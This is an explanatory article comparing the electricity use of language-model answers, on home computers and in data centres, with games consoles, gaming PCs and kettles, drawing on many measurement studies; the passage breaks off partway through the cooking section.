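# The energy use of AI compared with gaming, cooking and clothes drying, and whether it is an ethical problem

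## How a language model uses electricity, and how it is measured

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, run on computer chips that use a lot of electricity. Some people refuse to use them for that reason, while others reply that a video game or a clothes dryer uses more. ABC News' *AI is an energy and water hog* (2026) warned in June that every online query adds to our environmental footprint. Innes (2026), in *Should we worry about the environmental impact of our own use*, found that informed writers disagree. Some urge people to be more mindful of how they use AI, while others, including the writer Andy Masley, call any one person's effect negligible.

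### Power and energy

Power is the rate at which a device uses electricity, measured in watts (W). Energy is power multiplied by time, measured in watt-hours (Wh) or, for larger amounts, kilowatt-hours (kWh, 1,000 Wh). Researchers often report energy in joules (J). A joule is one watt for one second, so a watt-hour is 3,600 J. A microwave oven that draws 1,000 W uses 1,000 J, or 0.28 Wh, each second. *From Single-Shot QA to Continuous Perception* (2026) gives 943 J, or 0.26 Wh, for one query to a mid-sized model on a small computer board, which is just under what the microwave uses in a second.

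A server can use more energy when its graphics chips (GPUs), which do most of a language model's arithmetic, run at lower power. In *Where Does the Energy Go?*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) lowered the power cap on a server's GPUs from 400 W to 300 W each. The model then took 3.1 times as long to write the same amount of text, and the server used 2.5 times as much energy because all its parts had to stay on for longer.

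### What happens when a model answers

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its training is stored as a long list of numbers called parameters, and people describe a model's size by their number. A small model has around a billion parameters, and the largest have hundreds of billions or more.

A language model answers a prompt in two phases. In the reading phase, or prefill, it processes all the prompt's tokens at once and stores intermediate results for later use. This keeps the chip's arithmetic units busy at high power for a short time. In the writing phase, or decode, the model produces the answer one token at a time, and the chip has to fetch the parameters from memory again for each new token. This phase draws less power but goes on for hundreds or thousands of steps.

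*The Cost of Context* (Ruf and Detyniecki, 2026) measured the energy used for reading and writing separately on an Nvidia A100, a graphics chip for data centres. A model with 8 billion parameters read a prompt of 112,000 tokens, about the length of a novel, in 3.5 seconds and used 1,005 J, about as much as a microwave uses in a second. Writing a token took about 750 times as much energy as reading one, so writing 150 tokens, a longish paragraph, took as much energy as reading the whole prompt. The ratio depends on the set-up. With less efficient software, reading took more energy and the ratio fell to between 150 and 230. The tests also ran only one request at a time. *Towards Green AI* (2026) also found that writing uses most of the energy, except when the prompt is far longer than the answer, as in a task with 4,000 to 8,000 tokens to read and at most ten to write.

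The energy used to write an answer is roughly the number of tokens written times the energy per written token. Larger models use more energy per token. *Understanding the Energy Scaling of Large Language Model Inference Across Context Lengths* (Chkir, Danish and colleagues, 2026) measured 1.6 J per written token for a model with 1.3 billion parameters and 4.9 J for one with 7 billion. *A Systematic Characterization of LLM Inference on GPUs* (2025) found that energy per token rises almost linearly with model size from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, since a larger model draws more power and takes longer.

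Parameter count alone is a poor guide to a model's energy use, because many recent large models have a "mixture of experts" design, which uses only some of the parameters for each token. *Where Do the Joules Go?* (Chung, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared two models of nearly equal total size. The model with 30 billion parameters, which activates only 3 billion at a time, needed less than a third of the energy per token that the 32-billion model did.

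### Home computers, data centres and batching

Running a trained model to produce an answer is called inference. A local model runs on the user's own computer. Most people instead send requests over the internet to a data centre, a building full of servers. The operator can save energy there by batching, which means processing many users' requests at once on the same chip.

The saving comes mostly from those trips to memory. At the usual precision a model with 8 billion parameters takes up 16 gigabytes. Fetching all of that to write one token for one person is wasteful when the same fetch could produce a token for each of eight people. Niu, Sencer and colleagues (2026), in *The Token-Energy Law of LLM Decode*, express the data that the chip must read per written token as

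$$\frac{M}{B} + K L$$

where $M$ is the size of the parameters, $B$ the number of requests in the batch, $K$ the storage that each earlier token takes up, and $L$ the number of earlier tokens to which the model refers back. A bigger batch shrinks $M/B$ but leaves $KL$ alone, because every conversation has its own history. From these two quantities and the time per token, with coefficients fitted to each model and machine, Niu and colleagues predicted the average energy use of runs they had kept out of the fitting to within 3.73%.

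If fetching the parameters used all the energy, a batch of eight would cut the energy per token by seven eighths, or 87.5%. Chkir and colleagues measured cuts of 66% to 87%. The cuts were smallest for long histories in models designed to store more data per token, as expected from the formula.

Batching also makes better use of power that the chip draws anyway. Chung and colleagues explain that a graphics chip has a static power draw that hardly depends on how much work it is doing. When Luo and colleagues raised the traffic on their server from 1 to 16 requests per second, the power of its graphics chips rose only from 662 W to 802 W, while output nearly quadrupled, from 401 to 1,494 tokens per second. The whole server's energy per token fell by a factor of 3.2. But each user waits a little longer for each token.

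A local model usually serves one person, so it does not get this saving. But the models that fit on a home computer are small, and they need no cooling plant or reserve of idle servers. *Energy Efficiency of Locally Deployed LLMs* (Zähl, Dalipaj and colleagues, 2026), for example, covers models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters run on a gaming graphics card. Theory does not show which effect is larger.

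### Reasoning mode

Many models have a reasoning mode, in which they write many intermediate tokens before the answer. The chip does the same work for each of these as for any other token, and OpenAI charges for them as output (*Exstill*, 2026). The strongest open models, which anyone can download, now reason by default. Many let the user set the reasoning effort. On DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, raising the setting from 25 to 100 increased the average score on eight benchmarks from 67.1% to 76.3% and used about 2.5 times as many tokens.

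*Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) compared 44 pairs of runs on the same tests, with reasoning on in one run and off in the other. Reasoning multiplied energy use by 3.7 on average and raised the score by a median of 4.5 points. The score fell in eight pairs.

On a machine that handles one request at a time, reasoning mode uses more energy because it generates more tokens. Luo and colleagues found that it increased the number of tokens by 75% on competition mathematics problems, while the energy per token changed by less than 1%. In a busy data centre, the energy per token also rises, because long chains of reasoning fill up the chip's memory and leave room for fewer users. With one model on one chip, Chung and colleagues could batch 512 ordinary conversations but only 128 reasoning problems, and each token in the reasoning problems took about twice the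 energy. Coding agents, which call a model many times to plan, write and test software for one request, also increase the token count, since each call usually includes a longer record of the work so far.

### Training and inference

Training sets the model's parameters. A developer trains a model once, or in a few stages, whereas inference happens at every request. In *What you need to know about AI energy use*, an explainer from the research group Epoch AI, Ostrovsky compares the energy used in the final training run of Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, to the energy a town of 4,000 Americans uses in a year. The comparison leaves out earlier experiments and abandoned models, which use many times as much computing as the final run. A figure for the energy of one answer may leave out training and this earlier work, or include a share of their energy. That share depends on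 how many answers the model goes on to give, which nobody knows in advance.

The distinction between training and inference has also become less clear. To train a reasoning model, developers have it write many trial solutions and reward the good ones, and writing those solutions is effectively inference. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) reports that this step took 87% of the energy used to turn an open model, Olmo 3 32B, into a reasoning model after its basic training.

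### Instruments and system boundaries

Every energy figure has a system boundary, which defines what the figure counts. The boundary may take in only the chip, the whole computer, or also cooling, training and manufacture. In practice, it depends a good deal on which instrument the researchers had.

The cheapest way to measure a graphics chip's power use is with its built-in sensor. Most modern Nvidia graphics chips pass their supply current through a small, known resistance. The voltage across that resistance gives the current, and multiplying the current by the supply voltage gives the power, which free software can display. *Towards Energy-Efficient Large Language Model Inference* (2026), a review of the field, found that most studies rely on software readings, mainly from graphics chips.

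Yang, Adámek and Armour (2023), in *Part-time Power Measurements*, tested more than 70 chips and found that these readings had an error of about 5% in either direction. On the A100 and the H100, both common in data centres, the sensor sampled only a quarter of the running time. The reading for one program that ran for a third of a second ranged from 80 W to 200 W, depending on when the sensor sampled. Many chips also keep a running total of energy. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026) uses that total because the ordinary power reading is an average over one second, which is too long to measure a short answer.

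Even a perfectly accurate sensor on a graphics chip does not measure the power used by the rest of the computer. The server that Luo and colleagues studied drew 1,406 W during coding work: 785 W for the graphics chips, 333 W for the main processors, 14 W for the memory, and 274 W for the fans, power conversion and remaining parts. Across all their tests, the chip sensors missed 41–45% of the energy. That figure does not apply to every machine, since this server had two main processors that use a lot of power, and *TokenPowerBench* (2025) puts the graphics chips' usual share at more than 60%.

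A meter at the wall socket measures all of this, including the losses in the power supply. The same meter can measure a microwave or a games console, so the readings are directly comparable. Laboratory versions are very precise. *Guidelines for the Quality Assessment of Energy-Aware NAS Benchmarks* (2025) describes one, wired to the power supplies of a server, that has an error of 0.07% plus 0.04% of its measuring range. A wall meter cannot show which part or program used the electricity. Its reading also includes the power that the computer would have drawn while idle, and the experimenter has to decide whether to subtract it. The reading excludes a screen with its own plug, the internet router and the energy used to manufacture the machine.

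Outsiders cannot plug such a meter into a company's data centre, so the most complete figures for the big chatbots come from their operators. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes Google's method for its Gemini assistant. The company records the power its machines draw from their power supplies and multiplies it by the time each machine is assigned to the model, including idle time in reserve. It then multiplies by the power usage effectiveness (PUE), which is the data centre's total energy divided by the energy that reaches the computers, and divides the result by the number of prompts. Google's average PUE is 1.09, so cooling and other overheads add 9%. *From Tokens to Watt-hours* (Vartziotis, Kosteli and colleagues, 2026) cites an industry average of about 1.56.

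Google's account covers much more than the chips, but it omits training, the network outside its data centres and the user's own phone or laptop. It gives 0.24 Wh for the median text prompt in May 2025, compared with 0.10 Wh for the chips alone at the most efficient sites. Outsiders cannot repeat the measurement, and Chung and colleagues point out that a figure from one company's internal systems may not hold elsewhere.

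When no one has measured a model's energy use, researchers calculate it. Vartziotis and colleagues estimate the graphics chip's energy use from the model's size and the number of tokens. Their estimates for four models differed from measured values by 5% to 27%. That is accurate enough to distinguish a model that uses a lot of energy from one that uses little, but not to rank two similar models.

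### From watt-hours to carbon dioxide

The climate effect of a watt-hour depends on how the electricity was made. Carbon intensity is the grams of greenhouse gas emitted per kWh, and multiplying it by the energy used gives the emissions.

A large company can calculate the carbon intensity of its electricity in two ways. Google's location-based figure for 2024, which reflects the power grids where its data centres are located, was 345 g per kWh. Its market-based figure, which gives the company credit for the clean electricity it buys under contract, was 94 g per kWh. A prompt that uses 0.24 Wh therefore causes emissions of 0.083 g by the first method or 0.023 g by the second. Elsworth and colleagues use the market-based figure and add 0.010 g, mainly for manufacturing the hardware.

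Most households have no such contracts, so comparing a market-based emissions figure for AI with a grid-average figure for a clothes dryer gives AI an advantage unrelated to how much electricity either uses. At 345 g per kWh, running the microwave for one second emits about 0.1 g.

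## Measurements of language models running on home computers

The most detailed measurements of models on a home computer come from an August 2026 study by Zähl and colleagues at FH Aachen, a German university of applied sciences. They tested 18 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on one desktop computer with an Nvidia RTX 4060 Ti, a mid-range gaming graphics card. Five of the models have a reasoning mode that can be turned on or off, which makes 23 configurations.

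### The FH Aachen benchmark

Each configuration answered the same 15 prompts three times. Five prompts asked for a simple fact, such as the capital of France, five for a short explanation, and five for something long, such as a Python function with documentation and tests. The models ran in Ollama, a free program for running models at home. By default, Ollama supplies compressed models, typically with 4 or 8 bits per parameter instead of 16.

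The researchers loaded each model, sent it a throwaway prompt and left the card idle for ten seconds. They recorded the card's idle power for 20 seconds and then ran the prompts, reading its built-in power sensor twice a second. In most of the model names below, the number after the colon is the model's size in billions of parameters.

| Model | Energy per token (J) | Energy per prompt (J) | Energy per prompt with reasoning (J) |
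|---|---|---|---|
| qwen2.5:0.5b | 0.275 | 99 | |
| tinyllama:1.1b | 0.323 | 110 | |
| gemma3:1b | 0.537 | 267 | |
| deepseek-r1:1.5b | 0.611 | 157 | 621 |
| qwen3.5:0.8b | 0.621 | 319 | 2,244 |
| llama3.2:1b | 0.647 | 197 | |
| granite3.1-dense:2b | 0.928 | 362 | |
| gemma2:2b | 0.969 | 317 | |
| gemma4:e2b | 0.992 | 539 | 908 |
| qwen2.5:3b | 1.173 | 377 | |
| phi3:mini | 1.196 | 535 | |
| llama3.2:3b | 1.204 | 361 | |
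| phi4-mini:3.8b | 1.450 | 277 | |
| gemma3:4b | 1.529 | 832 | |
| qwen3.5:4b | 1.866 | 879 | 3,590 |
| mistral:7b | 2.360 | 759 | |
| deepseek-r1:7b | 2.438 | 748 | 1,839 |
| qwen2.5:7b | 2.478 | 821 | |

The smallest model used 0.275 J per token, and qwen2.5:7b used 2.48 J, nine times as much. The larger model drew more power, 119 W compared with 63 W, but most of the difference comes from its slower speed of 57 tokens per second, compared with 329 for the smallest model.

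Energy per prompt also depends on the length of the answer. The models phi4-mini and gemma3:4b used about the same energy per token, but gemma3:4b used three times as much per prompt because its answers were longer. Across all the configurations, a prompt used between 98.6 J and 3,590 J, or 0.03 to 1.0 Wh. A 1,000 W microwave uses that much energy in about 0.1 to 3.6 seconds.

The highest figure was for qwen3.5:4b in reasoning mode. With reasoning off, the same model used 879 J per prompt. Its energy per token hardly changed (1.87 J against 1.94 J), but with reasoning on it ran for 29 seconds and wrote around 2,000 tokens per prompt. Across the models, reasoning multiplied energy use by between 1.7 (gemma4:e2b) and 7 (qwen3.5:0.8b). With reasoning on, qwen3.5:0.8b used nearly three times as much energy per prompt as the much larger qwen2.5:7b did without it. *Energy and Cost Estimation of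 Local Large Language Models* (Ghaderi, 2026), a master's thesis on 18 models running on server cards, likewise found that reasoning produced three to five times as many tokens at a constant energy per token.

The main limitation of the Aachen figures is that they include only the graphics card's energy use. The sampling is also coarse, and because a small model can answer a factual question in less than half a second, some readings rest on one or two samples. This has little effect on the average energy per prompt, because long answers use most of the energy. Nobody graded the answers, so the table does not show whether a model that used 99 J gave useful answers.

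Two cruder tests suggest that the figures for the graphics card are about right. *Token to Energy*, a student project by Wu, Pronk and colleagues (2026), measured 0.215 J per token for qwen2.5:0.5b on an RTX 3060, compared with 0.275 J in Aachen. The technology company InventiveHQ ran a 7-billion-parameter coding model on an RTX 5060 Ti. The model wrote 81 tokens per second at 173 W, or 2.1 J per token.

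### Whole computers and larger models

Stevens (2024), in *Quickpost*, measured a whole desktop computer at the wall socket after hearing a podcast claim that ChatGPT needs 70 Wh to write a 100-word email. Stevens asked a local model for an email, and the computer used 0.236 Wh in the three seconds it took to answer, about a three-hundredth of the podcast's figure. Starting the computer used 2.67 Wh, about as much as eleven such emails. This was a single query on one machine, but it shows that a short local answer uses far less than 70 Wh even when the rest of the computer is included.

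A longer test gives a much higher figure per token. For *The Sweet Spot*, Mattheij ran four copies of a 13-billion-parameter Llama model on a computer with two RTX 3090 cards, for an hour or more at each of nine power limits. The whole machine used the least energy, 12.1 J per token, when the two cards were limited to a combined 450 W. It drew about 630 W at that setting, so at least 180 W went to parts other than the graphics cards. With a limit of 300 W, the cards generated tokens half as fast while the other parts kept drawing power, and the energy rose to 19.2 J per token. With a limit of 700 W, it was 16.2 J, because the cards drew more power without generating tokens any faster.

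These figures are high by today's standards. The model dates from 2023, the software has improved since, and each of the four copies fetched its own parameters, so there was no saving from batching. The finding about power limits still holds on newer models, however. jeanfbrito's *rtx 3090 power limit sweet spot* describes a test of Qwen 3.6 27B in which a 280 W limit saved about 70 W and reduced speed by less than 1%, though speed dropped sharply below 200 W. InventiveHQ found the same on its smaller card, where lowering the limit from 180 W to 150 W made the card 16% more efficient. A modest limit has little effect on speed because the card spends much of its time waiting for data from memory when generating text.

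Models of around 30 billion parameters now fit on a single gaming card, and some of them use less energy per token than the 7-billion-parameter models tested in Aachen. *token pricing*, a list of bookmarks by klotz, reproduces Arsen Apostolov's measurements of eight models on an RTX 3090. Qwen3-Coder, with 30.5 billion parameters, wrote 130 tokens per second while the card drew 233 W. That is about 1.8 J per token, so an answer of 500 tokens would take 0.25 Wh. Its mixture-of-experts design activates only about 3 billion parameters for each token. gemma4:26b used about 2.9 J per token.

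In the same test, gemma3:1b used about 1.1 J per token, twice as much as in Aachen. The 3090 is a bigger, older card, and gemma3:1b generated text on it barely faster than Qwen3-Coder did, so running such a small model on a big card wastes energy.

*Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs* (2026) reports the energy use of Gemma3-27B, a model that uses all its parameters for every token, on an RTX 5090, a top gaming card. The model used 864 Wh per million tokens, or 3.1 J per token, when answering questions about long documents, four requests at a time.

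### Why a busy server uses less energy per token

The clearest measurements of batching on a data-centre chip are in *Inference for Reasoning Models* (Verma, 2026), which tested several models on school mathematics problems using a single Nvidia H100. With one request at a time, Qwen3-8B used 4.70 J per written token. With 16 requests at once it used 0.32 J, and with 64 it used 0.10 J, a 47-fold reduction. The reduction was 44-fold for Llama-3.1-8B, 43-fold for Qwen3-32B, and 32- to 36-fold for a mixture-of-experts model and a compressed version of Qwen3-32B.

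If 64 requests together used only as much energy as one, each would use 1/64 as much. The H100 came fairly close to that because the problems and answers were short, so it had little history to fetch for each conversation.

With only one user, the H100 used more energy per token than the gaming card in Aachen, which took 2.4 to 2.5 J per token for models with about as many parameters. The comparison favors the gaming card, because Verma ran the 8-billion-parameter models at full precision, while the models run at home were compressed to about a third of that size. Still, it shows that using a server chip does not by itself save much energy.

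At a batch size of 64, the H100 used about a 25th of the gaming card's energy per token. Both figures leave out the rest of the computer. If the other parts of the server used 43% of its total energy, as in the tests by Luo and colleagues, and the data centre had the industry's average overhead for cooling, the H100's 0.10 J per token would rise to about 0.27 J. The gaming card alone would still use nine times as much.

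But not every server is busy or well set up. In *This Is Taking Too Long*, Krupp, Banwari and colleagues (2026) ran Mistral-7B on six kinds of data-centre chip, using standard research software and batches of eight. The chips used 3.3 to 4.0 J per token, more than the 2.4 J for the compressed Mistral model on the card in Aachen. The answers were long, which reduces the benefit of batching, and the model again ran at full precision.

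A gaming card can also save energy by batching requests. *Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs* reports that one RTX 5090 running OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B used 42 Wh per million tokens with 32 simultaneous requests and 25 Wh with 64. The latter is 0.09 J per token, about as good as Verma's best result on the H100, although for a different model. So a home computer uses more energy per token mostly because it has only one user, who can recover part of the difference by running many tasks at once.

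### Apple computers and "Intelligence per Watt"

In recent Macs, the main processor and the graphics processor share memory, so a Mac can hold models that are too large for a gaming card. Many people use Macs to run such models, but reliable energy figures are harder to find for Macs than for Nvidia cards.

*GreenBench* (Kannan, Firke and colleagues, 2026) reports 0.09 to 0.25 J per token for models of 3 to 9 billion parameters on a MacBook Pro with an M4 Pro chip, and concludes that the laptop is 30 to 40 times as efficient as data-centre chips with a single user. These numbers are not trustworthy. The software reading for the processor and graphics together peaked at 0.47 W, only 0.2 W above idle, and the researchers assumed 10 W for the whole laptop instead of measuring it. The speeds also look wrong. The paper reports that a 4.7-gigabyte model writes 97 tokens per second for short answers,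 which would require fetching about 455 gigabytes per second from memory that delivers at most 273.

*Cross-Family Speculative Decoding for Polish Language Models on Apple Silicon* (2026) estimates from the chips' rated power that Nvidia's L4, a server card known for its efficiency, uses 2.4 times as much energy per token as an Apple M2 Pro when running an 11-billion-parameter model for one user. The paper adds that the M2 Pro's advantage largely disappears when the server handles many requests at once.

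The largest comparison of home and server hardware is *Intelligence per Watt* (Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Stanford University and the company Together AI. The researchers ran more than 20 models on a million questions, taken from real ChatGPT conversations and from tests of reasoning and knowledge. Their main measure is accuracy divided by power, but they also report accuracy divided by energy, which is more relevant here.

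The energy a device uses per question depends on how long it takes to answer as well as on how much power it draws. An iPhone 16 Pro drew only 9.5 W while running a compressed 4-billion-parameter model, about a 25th of the power drawn by a Mac Studio, Apple's compact desktop. But the iPhone took 37 seconds per question and the Mac 3.5 seconds, so the gap in energy was much smaller, at about 350 J for the iPhone and 840 J for the Mac. The iPhone's answers were also less accurate.

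In their main comparison, Saad-Falcon and colleagues ran the same models, one question at a time, on a Mac Studio with an M4 Max chip and on Nvidia's B200, a recent data-centre chip. The B200 achieved 1.4 times the Mac's accuracy per watt and 1.6 to 2.3 times its accuracy per joule. With Qwen3-8B, their figures work out at about 15,100 J per question on the Mac and 6,600 J on the B200.

The Mac's power readings conflict with Apple's specifications. The study's accuracy and accuracy-per-watt figures imply that the Mac's graphics processor drew about 350 W, and the study lists 240 to 305 W in other tests. But Apple's *Mac Studio power consumption and thermal output (BTU) information* gives a maximum of 145 W at the wall for the entire computer, in a version with less memory. If the Mac drew 145 W throughout, answering a question with Qwen3-8B would take about 6,200 J, slightly less than on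 the B200. The study therefore does not establish whether the Mac or the B200 is more efficient for a single user.

The B200 measurements show the effect of batching without relying on the Mac's readings. When Saad-Falcon and colleagues raised the B200's batch size from 1 to 64, the energy per question fell by a factor of 12 to 20. For Qwen3-8B, it fell from 6,449 J to 548 J. The saving was smaller than Verma's, probably because the answers were much longer. Even with the lower figure for the Mac, the batched B200 used about an eleventh of the Mac's energy, counting the chip alone.

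On tasks that required several steps and the use of tools, Qwen3-30B, a model with around 30 billion parameters, used 3,280 J (0.9 Wh) per task on the Mac and 1,000 J (0.3 Wh) on a server with eight H100 chips. At 145 W, the Mac would have used at most 1,900 J, still nearly twice as much as the server. The model solved under 10% of the tasks on either machine, so the energy per solved task was far higher.

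The speed at which a machine reads the prompt also affects how much energy such tasks use. Tom's Hardware's *Exploring Apple Silicon's local AI performance with the Mac Studio* describes a test of the much larger gpt-oss-120b on three small desktop machines, with a long conversation already in memory. The Mac with the M4 Max generated text fastest, but a machine with Nvidia's GB10 chip used less energy because it read the prompt much faster. A machine with AMD's Strix Halo chip used the most energy.

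All these comparisons hold the model fixed, but a person choosing between a local model and a chatbot is often choosing between a small model and a very large one. Saad-Falcon and colleagues simulated a day with 80 million questions. They compared a server that answered every question with a 235-billion-parameter model, in batches of 16, with a mixed system in which Macs answered the questions that one of four small models could handle and the server answered the rest. The mixed system used 80% less energy than the server alone when the questions were sorted perfectly, and 64% less when the sorting was right 80% of the time. They attribute most of the saving to the smaller models, not to the Macs.

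A local model can use less energy than an online chatbot if it is small and good enough to answer the question. It is unlikely to use less energy than a busy server running the same model.

### A year of prompts and a year of idling

In Aachen the least efficient 7-billion-parameter model, qwen2.5:7b, used 0.23 Wh per prompt. This is close to Google's 0.24 Wh for a median Gemini prompt, although Google's figure covers far more than the chip. At that rate, 50 prompts a day use about 4 kWh a year, as much as running a 1,000 W microwave for 41 seconds a day. Reasoning raises the total. At 3,590 J (about 1 Wh) per prompt, the highest figure in the benchmark, 50 prompts a day use 18 kWh a year.

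Fifty prompts to qwen2.5:7b keep the card busy for less than six minutes a day, whereas a game can occupy the same card for hours. For the rest of the day the card waits. Zähl and colleagues measured idle power of 12 to 26 W with a model loaded. A card that idles at that rate all year uses

$$12\ \text{W} \times 8{,}760\ \text{h} \approx 105\ \text{kWh} \quad\text{to}\quad 26\ \text{W} \times 8{,}760\ \text{h} \approx 228\ \text{kWh},$$

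which is 25 to 54 times as much as the answers themselves.

The graphics card would draw part of the 12 to 26 W even with no model loaded, because it uses some power whenever the computer is on. The size of that part is unclear because Zähl and colleagues took idle readings only after loading a model. The readings did not rise with model size. The card idled at 25 W with llama3.2:1b in memory and at 16 to 20 W with the three 7-billion-parameter models. With qwen3.5:4b, it idled at 12 W before one series of prompts and 18 W before another. The higher readings may have been taken before the card had settled after its warm-up prompt, in which case it would not keep drawing 26 W for a year. Ollama also normally unloads a model after five minutes without a request.

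The idle draw also depends on the machine. Apple gives 6 W for an idle Mac Studio with an M4 Max and 9 W for one with the larger M3 Ultra. The 6 W is for the whole computer, and is half the lowest reading for the graphics card alone in Aachen. The M3 Ultra also idled at less than 10 W in Jeff Geerling's *1.5 TB of VRAM on Mac Studio*. A computer idling at 6 W for a year uses 53 kWh.

Zähl and colleagues give the example of a user who sends 100 prompts a day and gets answers of 300 tokens. They calculate that choosing the most efficient model over the least efficient would save this user 6.7 kWh a year, worth about €2. On the same assumptions, the least efficient model uses about 7.5 kWh a year, as much as running a microwave for 74 seconds a day. Doubling that to allow for the rest of the computer brings it to about two and a half minutes a day. The example therefore does not support the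 claim in their introduction that the energy of a 7-billion-parameter assistant over months "can rival that of other household appliances".

The remark can be true of a computer that someone leaves on all year just to run an assistant. Stevens's desktop drew roughly 60 W while starting Ollama and waiting for a query, which would come to over 500 kWh in a year. Saad-Falcon and colleagues also worry that efficient local models could encourage people to run agents around the clock and so increase total energy use. But if the computer would have been on anyway, for work or for games, the assistant adds only the energy used to generate its answers and any extra idle draw from keeping the model loaded.

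## Measurements of gaming, cooking and clothes drying

The energy used in gaming can be calculated by multiplying the average power by the hours of play. The energy used by household appliances is harder to determine because meals and loads of laundry vary in size. For some appliances, an official test defines one standard use, and government surveys estimate how much energy a household uses in a year.

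### Games consoles

Sony publishes power measurements for every version of its consoles. PlayStation's *Ecodesign* gives results from May 2026 for the current PlayStation 5. The console drew an average of 213 to 219 W in three games (Death Stranding 2, Demon's Souls and Call of Duty: Black Ops 7), 43 to 47 W in the menu and about 50 W when playing a Blu-ray film. It drew almost the same power in ordinary high definition as in 4K.

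Power use varied widely by game. The same console drew 88 W in Battlefield 4 and 105 to 110 W in Marvel's Spider-Man, both written for the older PlayStation 4. That was around half of what it drew in the newer games.

Sony has used Battlefield 4 in its tests for over a decade, so the results can also be used to compare consoles. The original PlayStation 4 drew 134 W in that game, and a later, slimmer version drew 74 W. The first PlayStation 5 drew 90 W, slightly more than today's version. In new games, however, the first PlayStation 5 drew 197 W and today's draws about 215 W. Sony changed two of the three games between the two tests, so the increase probably comes from the games rather than less efficient hardware.

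A console also uses electricity when nobody is playing. In its default rest mode the PlayStation 5 draws 0.3 W, or less than 3 kWh over a year. If the owner lets it stay connected to the internet and supply power to its USB ports, it draws 4.7 W. Over a year that is 41 kWh, about as much as 190 hours of playing a demanding game.

In 2022 Microsoft released a limited run of Xbox Series X and Series S consoles with energy meters in their power supplies. These consoles send anonymous readings from people's homes to Microsoft, which uses them to train statistical models that estimate each game's power use at the wall socket. Xbox reports that the Series X uses an average of 122 W in games, and the Series S, a smaller and less powerful console, uses 61 W. In other apps the averages are 51 W and 31 W.

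The Series X figure is little more than half of Sony's 215 W, mostly because the two companies measured different things. Sony chose three demanding games, while Microsoft's average covers whatever people play, including old and simple games. A PlayStation 5 owner who split their time evenly between new games at 215 W and PlayStation 4 games at 100 W would average just under 160 W. The console also has less to draw on the screen when people pause, wait in lobbies or read menus.

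Microsoft has not published a figure for the Series X in the games that Sony tested, so some of the gap may come from differences between the consoles. Microsoft also takes laboratory measurements on standardized hardware, which it recommends game developers use to compare games. The average from homes is the better guide for an ordinary hour of play, while Sony's figure is better for an evening with a new, graphically demanding game.

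### Gaming computers

Graphics card reviewers routinely measure power use during games. KitGuru's *Nvidia RTX 4060 Ti 8GB Review* gives an average of 152 W over twelve games at 4K for the card alone. The same type of card drew 119 W in the Aachen benchmark while qwen2.5:7b was generating an answer, so a game draws only about a quarter more power than a language model on this card.

The rest of the computer can use more power than the graphics card. KitGuru ran Cyberpunk 2077 for half an hour on a computer with the RTX 4060 Ti and measured about 350 W at the wall. It had an i9-13900KS, one of Intel's highest-power processors, so most home computers with this card would use less. The reading was highest at the lowest of three resolutions, because the card finishes each frame sooner and the processor has to work harder to keep up.

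Results for the card's successor, the RTX 5060 Ti, are similar. KitGuru's *Nvidia RTX 5060 Ti 16GB Review ft. Gigabyte & Palit* reports that the card drew just under 150 W on average over twelve games and 174 W in the heaviest, A Plague Tale: Requiem. In that game at 4K, the whole computer drew 301 W at the wall, which KitGuru considers a worst case. The FPS Review's *GIGABYTE GeForce RTX 5060 Ti GAMING OC 16G Video Card Review* (2025) gives 169 W for one version of the card.

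The RTX 5090, Nvidia's top gaming card, draws almost four times as much. In Cyberpunk 2077 at 4K with the highest graphics settings, the card alone averages about 560 W and the whole computer about 775 W. The review site LanOC measured 550 W for the card in Far Cry 6 and up to 648 W in a synthetic test written to push the card to its limit. The previous top card, the RTX 4090, draws about 417 W in the same Cyberpunk test. With Nvidia's upscaling software, which renders a smaller picture and enlarges it with a neural network, the RTX 5090's power draw falls to about 480 W, even with more elaborate lighting effects.

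The table converts these figures into yearly energy for someone who plays two hours a day. None of them includes the television or monitor.

| Device | Power while gaming (W) | Two hours a day for a year (kWh) |
|---|---|---|
| Xbox Series S, average in homes | 61 | 45 |
| PlayStation 5, Battlefield 4 | 88 | 64 |
| Xbox Series X, average in homes | 122 | 89 |
| PlayStation 5, three current games | 215 | 157 |
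| Computer with RTX 5060 Ti | 301 | 220 |
| Computer with RTX 4060 Ti and a top processor | 350 | 256 |
| Computer with RTX 5090 | 775 | 566 |

The three computers were running demanding games, so their figures can be compared with Sony's test but not with Microsoft's averages. Someone who mostly plays older games on a computer would use less electricity than the table shows.

### The Berkeley Lab study

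In the broadest study of gaming energy, now several years old, researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory measured 26 gaming systems, from cheap to expensive, for California's energy commission. *Toward Greener Gaming*, by Mills, Bourassa and colleagues (2019), describes tests with 37 games and 11 benchmark programs. The project's report, *A Plug-Loads Game Changer*, gives a range of 5 to more than 1,200 kWh a year per system, depending on the equipment and how people used it.

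Both publications found that energy use depends on more than hardware. Mills and colleagues found that it varied as widely with the choice of game as with hardware. The report goes further and concludes that users' behavior influences energy use more than technology does, and that game choice and the time spent in each mode of use have particularly strong effects. Sony's figures for old and new games on the same PlayStation 5 fit this finding well. Hours of play vary even more between people than power does between games.

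The hardware in the study is out of date, but the range is still plausible. A computer that draws 775 W would use 1,200 kWh in about 1,550 hours, or a little over four hours a day over a year. An Xbox Series S at 61 W would use 5 kWh in 82 hours, or about an hour and a half a week.

The range of 5 to 1,200 kWh counts only the equipment in the player's home. In cloud gaming, a server in a data centre runs the game and sends the picture over the internet, so the player's device can use very little energy. Mills and colleagues found that cloud gaming used markedly more energy than running the game at home when they included the data centre and the network. They estimated that all gaming in the United States used 34 billion kWh a year, or 2.4% of household electricity use, and that better hardware and software could cut this by about half without making the games worse to play.

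### Kettles, microwaves, hobs and ovens

A kettle's energy use follows from physics. Heating a litre of water by one degree Celsius takes 4.19 kJ, so bringing a litre from 15 °C to the boil takes at least

$$4.19\ \text{kJ} \times 85 \approx 356\ \text{kJ} \approx 0.10\ \text{kWh}.$$

The kettle uses a little more than that, because some heat goes into its walls and the air. Boiling only enough water for a 250 ml mug takes a quarter as much, about 25 Wh. Boiling a litre a day uses at least 36 kWh a year.

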